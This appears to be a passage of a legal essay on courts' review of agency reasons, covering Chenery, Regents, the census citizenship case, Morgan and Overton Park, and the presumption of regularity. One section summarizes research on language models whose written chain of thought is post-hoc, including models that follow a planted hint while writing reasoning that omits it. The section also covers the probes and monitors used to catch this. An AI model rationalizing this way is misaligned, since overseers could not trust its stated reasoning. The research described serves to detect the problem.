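Kavanaugh's version of the rule ensures that someone with authority has adopted the reason, but it does not connect that reason to the original decision, which somebody else had made in this case. Roberts's version tests for that connection. *Pretext, Reality, and Verisimilitude*, a law review article about truth-seeking in the Supreme Court, praises *Regents* for insisting on the actual reasoning behind a decision. This gives the majority slightly too much credit, because Roberts compared two documents and did not ask whether Duke had privately held the policy views that Nielsen later listed. If she had, the rule excluded part of the truth about why she acted.

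### When the court itself finds a better reason

Judges may not supply a better reason either. Harry Calcutt ran a Michigan bank. Its biggest borrowers, a group of 19 family-owned businesses, stopped repaying $38 million in loans. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises and insures banks, found that he had mishandled the loans and concealed their condition. It banned him from banking and fined him $125,000. The statute required the FDIC to find that his misconduct had harmed the bank or benefited him, and the FDIC counted three harms: a $30,000 write-off, $6.4 million in other loan losses, and the cost of investigations and lawyers.

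The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the FDIC had used too loose a test of causation. Under the right test, Calcutt was responsible for the $30,000 and only part of the $6.4 million, and the legal costs did not count. Two of the three judges still upheld the penalties because they thought the evidence supported them.

In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Sixth Circuit in an unsigned opinion because it should have sent the case back to the FDIC, as the government's lawyer agreed. A court may skip that step when there is "not the slightest uncertainty" about what the agency would do, for example because the law requires one result. But the FDIC could choose whether and how severely to punish Calcutt, and it had never considered whether the smaller harm deserved the same punishment.

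### Is the rule too strict?

The delegated-power justification fits *Calcutt* and the 1943 *Chenery* decision well. Congress gave the FDIC and the Commission a choice, and neither lawyers nor judges may make it for them. This justification cannot explain *Regents*, because Nielsen herself held the delegated power. Roberts relied there on accountability and on the need for courts and litigants to have a fixed set of reasons to review.

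Accountability requires that people can respond to the real grounds of a decision while their response can still matter. An official who says the law forbids a program implies that she has no choice. Critics will argue about the law, and may blame Congress or the courts. If she says the program is bad policy, they can argue with her about that. An official who gives the legal reason in public and the policy reason in court nine months later has avoided some of the argument over policy.

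Fixed reasons matter because litigation takes time. Three courts had already found flaws in Duke's explanation when the government asked the justices to consider Nielsen's. If new reasons were always admissible, challengers could defeat one and then have to start again on the next. But this supports a deadline for new explanations as much as a complete ban, since a court could consider one that came early enough for the challengers to answer.

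Critics mainly object to sending a case back to the agency when the result is almost certain. In *Chenery in the Trenches*, a post on the Notice & Comment blog from the day after *Calcutt*, the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley writes that every federal appeals court sometimes upholds a flawed decision when it is confident that the agency would decide the same way again. Most of these cases involve formal hearings in which the agency made a minor factual mistake, and they are especially common in disability and immigration law. The practice rests on the Administrative Procedure Act's harmless-error provision, which *Calcutt* did not mention. Bagley accepts that a strict rule might improve agencies' decisions over time, but he argues that it also makes them more expensive and that courts should try to weigh the two effects.

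The Supreme Court acknowledged the conflict in its 2025 e-cigarette case. The Food and Drug Administration had failed to consider applicants' marketing plans and argued that this had made no difference, as SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* explains. The justices did not settle the limits of this argument and gave the lower court little guidance, according to The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025). Sending a case back may be unnecessary if the error had no bearing on the agency's procedure or the substance of its decision, but showing that the agency would have reached the same result is not necessarily enough.

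*Chenery Unmasked*, an article on the limits of the duty to give reasons, goes further and argues that because late reasons are sometimes sensible, a flat ban on them was a mistake from the start. It says courts have responded by "cheating on Chenery". It proposes a flexible test of reasonableness instead, which courts could adopt on their own because the Constitution does not require the ban.

The *Chenery* litigation supports the critics. The Commission took two years to restate its position, the courts took two more to approve it, and the managers still lost. Such a delay is wasteful when the agency has only made a trivial factual mistake. The critics are less persuasive about a case like Calcutt's. An agency that learns it has overstated the harm might choose a smaller fine, and a judge who predicts otherwise is guessing at a choice the agency never made. In either kind of case, confidence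 that an agency would repeat its decision is not evidence that its stated reason was genuine.

### The English rule

English courts also refuse late reasons, and the leading case shows that they can refuse even a true one. A man who had moved to London from Greece asked Westminster City Council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account and received no reply, according to the case summary *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*. It refused him in a letter that gave reasons for finding that he had made himself homeless intentionally. When he challenged the decision, the council produced a sworn statement on behalf of the official who had made it. According to the statement, the letter had not given the true reasons, and the official had refused because the man had somewhere to live in Greece.

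In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the Court of Appeal refused to admit evidence of reasons "wholly different" from those in the council's decision letter, and held that the applicant was entitled to have the decision cancelled. Housing law required the council to give its reasons in writing. That duty would achieve little if the council could give inaccurate reasons and correct them only when somebody sued.

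The result is close to Roberts's position and hard to reconcile with Kavanaugh's, since the evidence came from the decision-maker's side and was more than a lawyer's argument. If the sworn statement was honest, the court excluded the real reason and held the council to a false one. This is a sensible penalty for a misleading letter, but a court applying the rule may never consider why the official really acted.

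American law seems to leave more room than English law for elaborating on reasons later. In the Hartsville bank case, the justices were willing to hear more from the Comptroller. A case list attached to the summary of *Regina v Croydon London Borough Council, ex parte Graham* records a 2001 Court of Appeal ruling that England's Special Educational Needs Tribunal should not expand on its reasons after someone had appealed, unless the circumstances were exceptional. The comparison is imperfect, because a tribunal is more like a court than an agency.

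### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

The chain of thought that a language model writes before its answer resembles a contemporaneous reason. An explanation that a user requests afterwards resembles the lawyer's brief, because it has to fit an answer already given. In one respect it is closer to Nielsen's memo, since the model that gave the answer usually writes the explanation too. Kavanaugh's version of the rule would therefore admit it, and Roberts's would exclude it. Roberts's version suits AI better, because a model's later explanation may not draw on whatever produced its answer.

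A supervisor could follow Roberts by judging a model on its chain of thought and ignoring later explanations. The model could not then offer a new reason each time the supervisor rejected one. But reasons written before an answer may still have been written after the decision. An officer can make up her mind on Monday, write a memo justifying her decision on Tuesday and sign the refusal on Wednesday. A model can similarly reach an answer before it writes its reasons, because it does a great deal of internal computation before it writes each word.

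Researchers can try to find when a model settles on an answer by training a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the final answer from the language model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes text). They can also interrupt the reasoning and force an immediate answer. They then compare the results with those of a monitor, usually another language model, that reads only the written reasoning. If the probe or the forced answer matches the final answer long before the monitor can identify it, the model probably settled earlier than its text suggests.

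*Reasoning Theater* (2026) made this comparison for two models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, but the monitor could not identify the answer until later. This gap was much larger on easier tasks, which suggests that the written steps contribute more to the answer when a problem is hard.

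Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how likely each answer was after every step of the reasoning. Across a variety of tasks, they found that models typically made some temporary guesses and then moved sharply to a stable, confident answer. The shift often happened in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and the remaining steps left the probability of the final answer unchanged. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

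On these findings, a single chain of thought can contain both kinds of reason. The steps before the model settles on an answer may help determine it, and the later ones resemble a brief for a decision already made. The later steps may still be useful, since a check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged. But if removing them barely reduced accuracy, such checks can't have corrected many answers on the tasks studied. The 55% is also a maximum, so it doesn't mean that half of all written reasoning comes too late to affect the answer.

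Individual examples differ in when the model settles on its answer. In one from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the model had internally settled on an answer while its written working calculated a different value, and it then wrote that the solution matched none of the choices. In another, the model became certain only as it wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", after the step that contained the inference. The researchers chose these as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often either pattern occurs.

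Early signs of a model's decision can also be signs that the decision is bad. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favoring one option. Sometimes a model switched to that option and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted this as well as a monitor that read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. In these cases the model wrote its reasoning before its answer, but the conclusion was already partly predictable before the reasoning began.

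Being able to predict a decision doesn't show that it has been made, since a lawyer who knows a judge well may predict the ruling while the judge is still undecided. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) raises a similar problem for probes, which may detect concepts that bear on the answer, such as whether a statement is plausible, rather than a stored choice of "A". A stronger test is to alter the internal signal and see whether the answer changes. With a reasoning model, one specially trained to deliberate before answering, the researchers had some success in predicting answers but little in changing them this way. Tests that change the input instead can show whether a reason mattered, but not when the model decided.

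Settling on an answer early can also be efficient. As *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* points out, a model that is already confident gains little by working the answer out again. If it makes a mistake halfway through its written reasoning, it may do better to return to its first answer than to continue from the mistake. The user then gets a correct answer with reasoning that does not support it.

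## How did the Supreme Court decide that a reason was contrived?

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court sent an agency's decision back because the stated reason was a pretext, meaning it was not the real basis of the decision. This went further than hard-look review and the contemporaneous-reasons rule, under which courts do not test whether an agency's stated reason had anything to do with its decision. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented on this point, wrote that the Court had never before rejected an adequate explanation solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity.

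### The citizenship question

The Constitution requires a count of the population every ten years. The results determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives and affect electoral districts and federal funding. Congress has given the job to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Census Bureau. Between 1820 and 1950, the census usually asked every household about citizenship or place of birth. Later censuses asked only a sample of households, and by 2010 the question had moved to a separate survey that reaches about 2.6% of households. The Bureau has long opposed asking every household again because it expects that some noncitizens would not respond, which would make the count less accurate.

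In March 2018 Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask everyone about citizenship. He wrote in his memo that the Justice Department had requested the question to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which forbids states from diluting minority votes when they draw districts. Courts hearing such cases need to know whether a minority group has enough voting-age citizens to form a majority in a district. The existing survey had wide margins of error and did not give figures for census blocks, the small areas used to build districts.

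The Bureau recommended getting the data from other agencies' records, such as those of the Social Security Administration. Ross objected that these records were missing for more than 10% of the population and decided to use both the records and the question.

### How the evidence came out

Eighteen states sued in New York, along with cities, counties and groups that work with immigrants. In June 2018 the government filed the administrative record, which included the Justice Department's letter of December 2017 and the Bureau's analyses. Soon afterwards it added a supplemental memo from Ross, which showed that he had prompted the request he said he was answering. He had been considering the question since early 2017, and had asked the Justice Department whether it "would support, and if so would request" its inclusion.

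The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete, and Judge Jesse Furman ordered the government to complete it. The two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of emails and other internal material. Furman also allowed extra-record discovery (court-ordered access to evidence outside the administrative record), which the challengers used to question officials under oath. The Supreme Court put the questioning of Ross himself on hold, and it never took place.

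The evidence showed that Ross began taking steps toward a citizenship question about a week after he took office. According to *Can Agencies Lie?* (Thorlin, 2021), a law review article that summarizes Furman's findings, Ross had reportedly asked for the question by March 10, 2017, and sent an email in May asking why nothing had happened. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts to request the question. When both attempts failed, he asked staff whether Ross could add it without a request.

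Commerce staff also suggested the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The division expressed interest only after Ross personally contacted Attorney General Jeff Sessions. The Justice Department sent its letter on December 12, 2017. The Bureau offered to discuss other ways of supplying the data, but Sessions barred his staff from meeting with it. Ross issued his memo on March 26, 2018. He also told Congress under oath that the Justice Department's request was his sole reason.

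Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, thought these facts did not fit the memo's explanation, but Thomas saw nothing improper in them.

| Evidence | What Roberts took it to show | How Thomas explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Ross pursued the question early on, with no hint that he was thinking about voting rights | Voting rights did not prompt the project | New secretaries often arrive with policy preferences, and Ross may have had several reasons |
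| The policy director looked for "the best rationale" | The department chose the result before the reason | Ross favored a policy and his staff looked for support |
| The director first approached two offices that do not enforce the Voting Rights Act | A request from any willing agency would do | Citizenship data could also help with national security and illegal immigration |
| The Civil Rights Division expressed interest only after Ross contacted Sessions | Ross had solicited the request he claimed to be answering | Officials in both departments agreed that the question would help |
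| Commerce staff contributed heavily to the letter, which asked for a census question and not just for better data | The letter reflected what Commerce wanted | A senior civil rights official drafted it, five other lawyers reviewed it, and it explained why census data would be better |
| The Justice Department refused to discuss alternatives with the Bureau | It had little interest in the data | The Bureau wanted to talk it out of the request, so a meeting seemed pointless |

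Roberts accepted much of Thomas's case, including that an agency head may arrive with a policy in mind, ask other agencies for support and have lawyers work out the legal basis. He wrote that "no particular step in the process stands out as inappropriate or defective". But Ross had described a routine request from another agency, while the evidence as a whole showed that his department had gone "to great lengths" to obtain one. Roberts called this "a significant mismatch" and concluded that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived".

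Weighing the evidence as a whole makes sense because several weak clues can add up to a strong case. If each of the six facts in the table were twice as likely if the reason was contrived as if it was genuine, and the facts were independent, all six together would be 64 times as likely. But the facts are not independent. If Ross first wanted the question for some other purpose and later came to believe that it would also help enforce the Voting Rights Act, most of the six would follow even though his stated reason was partly genuine.

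The director's inquiry about acting without a request is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that Ross might have added the question even if the Justice Department had no use for the data.

The Court never identified the real reason. Furman had found that Ross acted for reasons that were unknown but unrelated to voting rights. Some challengers alleged discrimination, but Furman held that they had not proved it. The evidence could therefore show that the stated reason was false without revealing the true one.

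### A reasonable decision with a false reason

Five justices, including Roberts and Thomas, held that adding the question was reasonable. It would have reduced the number of people whose citizenship the Bureau had to estimate from about 35 million to 13.8 million, although about 500,000 people would have answered wrongly and about 9.5 million answers would have conflicted with other records. The Bureau had "high confidence" that it could develop an accurate model for the 35 million, but it had not yet done so and doubted that it would ever have fully adequate data to check the model against.

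The Bureau also predicted that the question would reduce responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%. It based this mainly on comparing short questionnaires with longer ones that included a citizenship question. The longer ones asked more than 45 questions, so their length might have discouraged people from responding. Roberts held that it was up to Ross to weigh these uncertainties.

The other four justices, in an opinion by Justice Stephen Breyer, would have rejected the decision whether or not the reason was a pretext. Breyer cited the Bureau's estimate that the question would cause 630,000 more households not to respond, and he thought it would also make the citizenship data less accurate. Only Roberts thought both that the decision was reasonable and that the reason was contrived, so his vote decided both issues.

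Roberts began his discussion of pretext with four propositions he considered settled. An agency must disclose the basis of its action. A court ordinarily judges the explanation the agency gave at the time, using the existing record, because inquiring into officials' motives intrudes on another branch of government. A court may not reject a stated reason simply because the agency also had unstated ones, or because politics influenced the decision. A court may, however, inquire into officials' thinking if there is a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

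Agencies must disclose the basis for a decision but may keep some of their reasons private, which seems contradictory. Thorlin reconciles the two rules by distinguishing a decision's basis, which is its legal support, from the reasons that caused it. Roberts's own explanation was that agencies' policy decisions routinely reflect politics, public relations, interest groups and foreign affairs, and that agencies don't list all of these influences. If courts struck down every decision that had an unstated motive, they would uphold few major policies.

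The census case was different because voting rights was the only reason Ross gave, and Roberts found that it had played "an insignificant role". Under the same approach, an officer who refused Dana Ruiz's boathouse permit could give flooding as the reason if the officer had worried about it, even if the officer also disliked Ruiz. The officer could not give that reason if Ruiz could prove that the officer never thought about flooding until writing the letter.

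The two halves of Roberts's opinion are in some tension. Flesch (2022) points out in *Honesty in Reason* that the Bureau's experts worked from a false premise, because the Justice Department did not need the data. Ross argued that better citizenship data was worth the risk of a less accurate count, and he said the data would be used to enforce the Voting Rights Act. If that use was invented, he had much less to weigh against the risk. The decision was therefore reasonable only if one accepted his explanation, as Roberts did in the first half of the opinion but not in the second.

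### Why the Court only sent the decision back

The government had conceded in the trial court that a finding of pretext would justify a remand. Roberts wrote that the Court did "not hold that the agency decision here was substantively invalid". Ross could therefore try again with a better explanation. But the government had said it needed to finalize the census form for printing by the end of June 2019, and the Court ruled on June 27.

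Some commentators expected the question to return anyway. *Thoughts on the Chief's Strategy in the Census Case*, a post on the legal blog Take Care, called this "extremely likely" and suggested that Roberts intended it. In *Census symposium*, a commentary published the day after the ruling, Nou also thought the department would probably try again. She cited a study in which agencies were able to pursue the same policy in about 80% of the rulemakings that courts had sent back as arbitrary.

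These predictions were wrong. In July the administration briefly looked for another way to add the question, then gave up. President Donald Trump instead ordered federal agencies to share their citizenship records with the Commerce Department, a plan similar to the Bureau's original recommendation. *Equality Is a Brokered Idea* (Tsai 2020) credits the ruling with keeping the question off the 2020 census. The printing deadline probably mattered too. *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* (Murray 2020) argues that an agency with more time would return with another pretext.

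The Commerce Department's inspector general told congressional leaders in July 2021 that Ross had misrepresented the reasons for the citizenship question when he testified, according to Flesch. The Justice Department declined to prosecute Ross.

### Thomas's objections

Thomas, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, began with the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lists six grounds for setting aside an agency's action, none of which mentions pretext. Roberts relied instead on the purpose of requiring reasons, which is to give courts and the public "genuine justifications" to examine. He wrote that accepting contrived reasons "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise". This explains why a court might want a sincerity rule, but it doesn't show that Congress enacted one. However, the statute doesn't list the four grounds in the airbag case either.

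Thomas also thought the evidence was too weak. Even if pretext could make a decision unlawful, he argued, the challengers had to show that the stated reason "did not factor at all" into the decision, and they had shown only that Ross had other reasons too. Thomas relied on the presumption of regularity, the starting assumption that officials acted properly and for the reasons they gave. Under that presumption, he argued, if two readings of the evidence were equally plausible, the Court had to choose the one in which Ross had not acted in bad faith.

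Roberts replied, borrowing a phrase from an earlier opinion by Judge Henry Friendly, that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". He clearly found one reading more plausible than the other, but did not say how much evidence it takes to overcome the presumption.

Thomas thought the process was no sham because Ross had listened to the Bureau. Ross was at first inclined to add the question without also using existing records. In his memo, he called the Bureau's plan to use only those records a "potentially appealing solution", but he found shortcomings in it and chose to use both. But Thomas's evidence that Ross considered leaving the question out came from the memo whose sincerity was in dispute. A secretary determined to have the question could also have been flexible about what to combine with it.

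Roberts agreed with Thomas that Furman had allowed discovery too early, when the evidence justified only an order to complete the record. But he held that the 12,000 pages then added, which the government accepted as part of the record, largely justified the discovery afterwards. Furman had found those pages sufficient to prove pretext without any testimony. Thomas objected that Roberts never identified which of the new documents made the strong showing of bad faith that the law required.

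Finally, Thomas warned that opponents could make similar accusations against almost any important policy. His example was the Federal Communications Commission's 2015 order regulating broadband providers. A dissenting commissioner had said that the agency changed its position because "President Obama told us to do so", and a report by Republican Senate staff described pressure from the White House and concern among the agency's career staff. Thomas hoped that the census ruling would not be applied to later cases.

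Roberts answered that courts should rarely see such an extensive record. His third proposition also covers much of the broadband example, because White House pressure does not invalidate an order whose stated reasons played a real part. Thorlin adds that opponents already challenge most major rules in court and cannot get extra discovery without first showing bad faith. These points make a flood of successful claims unlikely, but they do less to answer Thomas's complaint that even failed accusations of pretext can cause delay.

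### May an agency give a reason it does not believe?

Murray argues that the Act allows an agency to do this if the stated reason is good enough to support the decision. He points out that courts uphold an arrest if the facts known to the officer justified it, even if the officer had another motive. Courts also uphold statutes without asking whether Congress believed the arguments for them, although Murray concedes that Congress, unlike an agency, need not give reasons. He adds that the duty to explain makes officials think harder, whether or not they believe the explanation they publish.

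The census case is a poor example of that last benefit. The Bureau's analysis led Ross to change his plan, but the Bureau compared ways of meeting the Justice Department's supposed need, so its analysis could not help anyone judge whether the question was a good way to achieve whatever Ross really wanted.

Murray is more convincing about what the Court's rule misses. An agency can still hide its main reason if the reason it states played some part in the decision. It can also publish several false reasons alongside one it believes. He predicts that agencies will protect themselves by adding more reasons. Flesch defends the ruling but recommends that agencies state at least two reasons, since Ross had nothing left to rely on when his only one failed.

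Murray would treat pretext as evidence of a forbidden motive, such as racial discrimination, but not as unlawful in itself. A pretext could help challengers obtain internal documents, but they would lose unless they proved the forbidden motive. American courts treat employers roughly this way. An employer who cites budget cuts when firing someone for incompetence has lied but has not necessarily discriminated. Under Murray's rule, the citizenship question would have survived on the evidence at trial. But Murray notes that Furman strongly suggested the challengers could have proved discrimination if they had been able to question Ross.

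Thorlin defends the ruling by comparing an agency to a car mechanic. Customers rely on mechanics because they can't judge the work themselves. If a customer overhears one mechanic telling another that they can sell her new tires by saying the old ones look rough, she should trust the advice less, even if the tires do look rough. Judges likewise defer to agencies because agencies know more, and they should defer less when they learn that an agency did not base its decision on its expertise. Thorlin would therefore deny the presumption of regularity to an agency caught using a pretext, and would apply stricter review if it tried to reissue the same rule. This would make it harder for the agency to succeed with a second pretext, which is the outcome Murray fears.

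The comparison works well for a 2008 case that Thorlin describes, about whether the bald eagles of the Sonoran Desert needed separate protection. Political superiors had given officials at the Fish and Wildlife Service the answer, and one email read "now we need to find an analysis that works". The comparison fits the census case less well, since the experts there openly opposed the citizenship question, and Roberts deferred to Ross because Congress had given him the choice, not because he knew more about statistics.

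Thorlin also sets out a strong argument against his own position. It may seem odd to strike down a well-supported rule because of what officials were thinking, when nobody asks whether a driver keeps to the speed limit from conscience or from fear of a fine. But an agency, unlike a driver, has to explain its decisions, and other people rely on those explanations.

Flesch imagines a small business owner who objects to a proposed minimum wage of $20 an hour. The Labor Department cites the cost of living and inequality, and the owner submits comments disputing those points. Later the owner learns that Silicon Valley executives had pushed for the rule to squeeze out small businesses. The owner's comments could not address that reason because the owner didn't know about it.

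Eidelson, in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, makes a similar argument about voters. Roberts wrote that reasons should be open to scrutiny by "courts and the interested public", and Eidelson puts great weight on the mention of the public. In his view, the Court was making the administration defend its real choices politically as well as legally. As The Regulatory Review's *Rejecting Two-Faced Explanations by Agencies* (2021) summarizes his point, people cannot hold an agency to account if they cannot evaluate its actual reasons. Eidelson compares this to declining to visit an elderly relative in a nursing home. Someone might stay away for fear of passing on an infection, or to watch television at home. The decision is the same, but the two reasons deserve different reactions and suggest different behavior in future.

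The Court's rule gives the public only part of this protection. In Flesch's example, the wage rule might survive if the cost of living had also played a real part, because Roberts accepted that unstated pressure from interest groups is normal. After the census ruling, the administration dropped the question without giving the Court a new reason to review, so the ruling did not produce an honest explanation either.

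Krent (2022), in *The Roberts Court's Review of Administrative Action*, doubts that the Court is mainly interested in real reasons. He cites *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), where the Court upheld restrictions on travel to the United States despite the president's earlier statements about Muslims. Roberts repeatedly stressed that several agencies had first carried out a worldwide review. In the case about the DACA immigration program, the Court rejected a claim of discrimination after finding nothing irregular in the steps leading to the program's end. Krent concludes that the Court rewards careful process more than it uncovers motives. The travel case supports his conclusion, but the census case is harder to reconcile with it, because Roberts rejected the reason even though he found no defective step.

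Nou reads the ruling more narrowly, as a requirement that a pretext at least be plausible. On this reading, agencies can still give technical reasons for political decisions if the record makes those reasons credible. This may be how the rule works in practice, but Roberts objected to more than the plausibility of Ross's explanation, since he had already found that it could support the decision. If the explanation played no real part in the decision, however, the Court had reviewed an argument that Ross never acted on. This justification for the ruling is more modest than Flesch's or Eidelson's, and it explains why a single genuine reason can be enough even when an agency does not disclose its other reasons.

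## When may a court look behind the stated reason?

The challengers in the census case won because they obtained thousands of pages of internal emails. Most people who suspect an agency of hiding its real reason never see such records. Courts begin with the presumption of regularity, so they normally take officials at their word. A separate rule protects officials from having to testify about how they reached their decisions. A challenger needs evidence to overcome either protection, and the agency usually holds the best evidence.

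The Supreme Court gave the presumption its standard form in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). The government had seized German-owned chemical patents during the First World War and sold them to a private foundation, but later sued to undo the sale. The Court refused, and held that courts presume officials have done their duty unless there is clear evidence otherwise.

### The Morgan cases

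The rule protecting officials' thinking came out of a long dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, capped the fees of firms that sold livestock there on commission. The firms complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court let them try to prove it, because the statute required a full hearing and "the one who decides must hear".

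The evidence filled thousands of pages, and Wallace testified that he had dipped into it to get its drift, read the firms' briefs and talked to his staff. When the case returned in 1938, the Court canceled the order because the officials who had argued for lower fees had also drafted Wallace's findings, and the firms had never had a fair chance to answer them. But the Court also said that courts should not probe a secretary's mental processes if he has given the hearing the law requires.

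Wallace decided the matter again, and a trial court again let the firms question him at length about how he had studied the evidence and consulted his subordinates. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the court should never have allowed this. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and Frankfurter thought courts owed an agency the same respect.

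The comparison with judges is weaker than it looks. An appeals court can decide a legal question for itself, so it doesn't much matter whether the trial judge believed his own opinion. A court reviewing an agency mostly defers to the agency's choices and relies more on its candor. The practical arguments for the rule are better. Without it, a cabinet secretary, who signs many decisions that other people have prepared, could spend much of the year testifying about them. Staff who expected lawyers to question them about every discussion might also stop giving frank advice.

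### A highway through a park

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court explained when a court may look behind an agency's stated reason. Planners wanted to run a six-lane interstate through Overton Park, a 342-acre park in Memphis, Tennessee. The road would have destroyed 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. Congress had allowed federal money for roads through public parks only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. Transportation Secretary John Volpe approved the route in 1969 without explaining why he thought there was no such alternative.

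Local residents sued, and the government responded with sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit. Two lower courts relied on these statements to uphold the decision, but Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Supreme Court, dismissed them as post-hoc rationalizations. He told the trial judge to review the full record that Volpe had when he made the decision. Marshall wrote that the presumption of regularity applied to Volpe's decision but did not shield it from a "thorough, probing, in-depth review".

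If the record did not reveal Volpe's reasoning, the judge could make officials testify. Marshall reconciled this with the *Morgan* rule by noting that Secretary Wallace had made written findings when he decided, while Secretary Volpe had not. When an official has made such findings, a court may inquire into his thinking only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Without them, questioning the people involved might be the only way to review the decision.

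After a trial, the judge sent the decision back to Volpe, who declined in 1973 to approve the park route, and the interstate never went through the park.

Marshall's distinction gives officials a strong incentive to write down a reason. In the Hartsville bank case two years later, the justices held that even a "curt" letter was enough to limit review to the existing file. Because an explanation provides this protection whether or not it is true, an official who writes a false reason on the day of the decision may be better protected from questioning than an honest one who writes nothing. That is partly justified, because a written reason gives the court something to check against the evidence.

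### From the letter to the witness stand

Courts can inquire at four levels, and they demand more from the challenger at each successive level. Dana Ruiz's case illustrates them. The permit officer refused Ruiz's boathouse, saying that "the site floods".

1. **The stated reason.** The court reads the refusal letter and the file that the agency hands over. This is ordinary hard-look review, and Ruiz needs no special evidence to get it.
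2. **The completed record.** The agency compiles the file and may leave out material that it considered. Ruiz can ask for the rest if she can point to a gap, such as a letter that mentions two site visits when the file contains a report of only one.
3. **Documents outside the record.** These might include the officer's messages to a friend about the complaint Ruiz once filed. To use them as proof of a false reason, Ruiz usually has to make the strong showing of bad faith. Courts are more relaxed about outside material that only explains technical background.
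4. **Sworn questioning.** The officer answers questions from Ruiz's lawyer under oath. Courts are most reluctant to allow this when the witness runs the agency.

A court can order several of these steps together. The Just Security essay *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* describes a recent case about mass layoffs at the Department of Education. The government said it wanted to make the department more efficient, but officials had publicly said they intended to shut it down. The court ordered the department to complete the record, add its decision-making materials and submit to limited discovery about the real reason.

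Requiring evidence of bad faith before a challenger can search for evidence of bad faith is circular. In practice, challengers get past this requirement when someone in government lets the motive slip or talks about it openly, as happened with Wilbur Ross's supplemental memo in the census case and officials' public statements in the Education Department case. According to Just Security, officials used to avoid publicizing their improper motives, but senior figures in the second Trump administration often announce theirs while agencies give the courts technical explanations. This makes pretext easier to prove, but challengers are still far more likely to prove it when officials are indiscreet. If the officer never mentions the grudge to anyone, Ruiz will probably not get any evidence beyond the file.

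### The presumption as a starting probability

The presumption can be understood as an estimate of how often officials give false reasons, made before looking at the evidence in a particular case. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of agency reasons are contrived, so that 10,000 decisions include 200 contrived reasons and 9,800 genuine ones. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as an email asking staff to find a justification for a decision already made, appears in 60% of the contrived cases and 5% of the genuine ones.

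The sign will appear in 120 contrived cases and 490 genuine ones, so a judge who sees it should put the probability that the reason is contrived at 120 in 610, or about 20%. A contrived case is twelve times as likely to show the sign as a genuine one, but the reason is still probably genuine because genuine reasons are far more common overall.

Now suppose the same case also shows a different warning sign, which occurs at the same rates as the first. Suppose too that the two signs are independent, meaning that finding one does not make the other more or less likely among contrived cases or among genuine ones. Then 72 contrived cases and about 25 genuine ones show both signs, so the probability that the case is contrived rises to about 75%.

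| What the judge has found | Contrived cases that fit | Genuine cases that fit | Probability the reason is contrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| One sign | 120 | 490 | 20% |
| Two independent signs | 72 | about 25 | 75% |
| Two signs that often occur together in genuine cases | 72 | 147 | 33% |

In the last row, the signs are not independent. Suppose the officer refused Ruiz within an hour of receiving her application, and the refusal letter contains no details about her plot. Both facts are a little suspicious, but they can have the same innocent cause, since an honest officer with 40 applications to finish by Friday might decide quickly and write a vague letter. If 30% of genuine cases with a hasty decision also have a vague letter, instead of the 5% expected if the signs were independent, the second sign raises the probability only to about 33%. If a vague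 letter always accompanied a hasty decision, the probability would stay at 20%. So a lawyer who lists ten suspicious facts may have only two or three separate pieces of evidence.

Failing to find a sign is much weaker evidence than finding one. If the judge looks for the email and doesn't find it, the probability that the stated reason was contrived falls from 2% to slightly under 1%, because 40% of contrived cases contain no such email.

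The example also suggests why courts proceed in stages. A probability of 20% is far too low to justify disbelieving an official, but it may be high enough to make an agency search its files again. Making a cabinet secretary testify is more burdensome and intrusive, so a court can reasonably require stronger evidence first. Nobody knows the true percentages, and the Supreme Court has never defined "a strong showing" numerically.

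The legal presumption is more than an estimate, because it also determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. If the law requires clear evidence before a court may find that an official lied, a judge who thought a reason was 60% likely to be contrived might still have to accept it. Judges can therefore reach different results even when they agree on the probabilities. Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in the census case relied partly on the presumption's role in deciding unclear cases.

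### What has changed since 2025

A judge who starts at 20% instead of 2% will reach 75% after a single sign. Many federal judges appear to have raised their starting point since January 2025, when Donald Trump began his second term.

The fullest count is Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025). It groups cases by whether courts raised concerns that the government was not complying with their orders, distrusted information or statements from the government, or found government conduct arbitrary and capricious.

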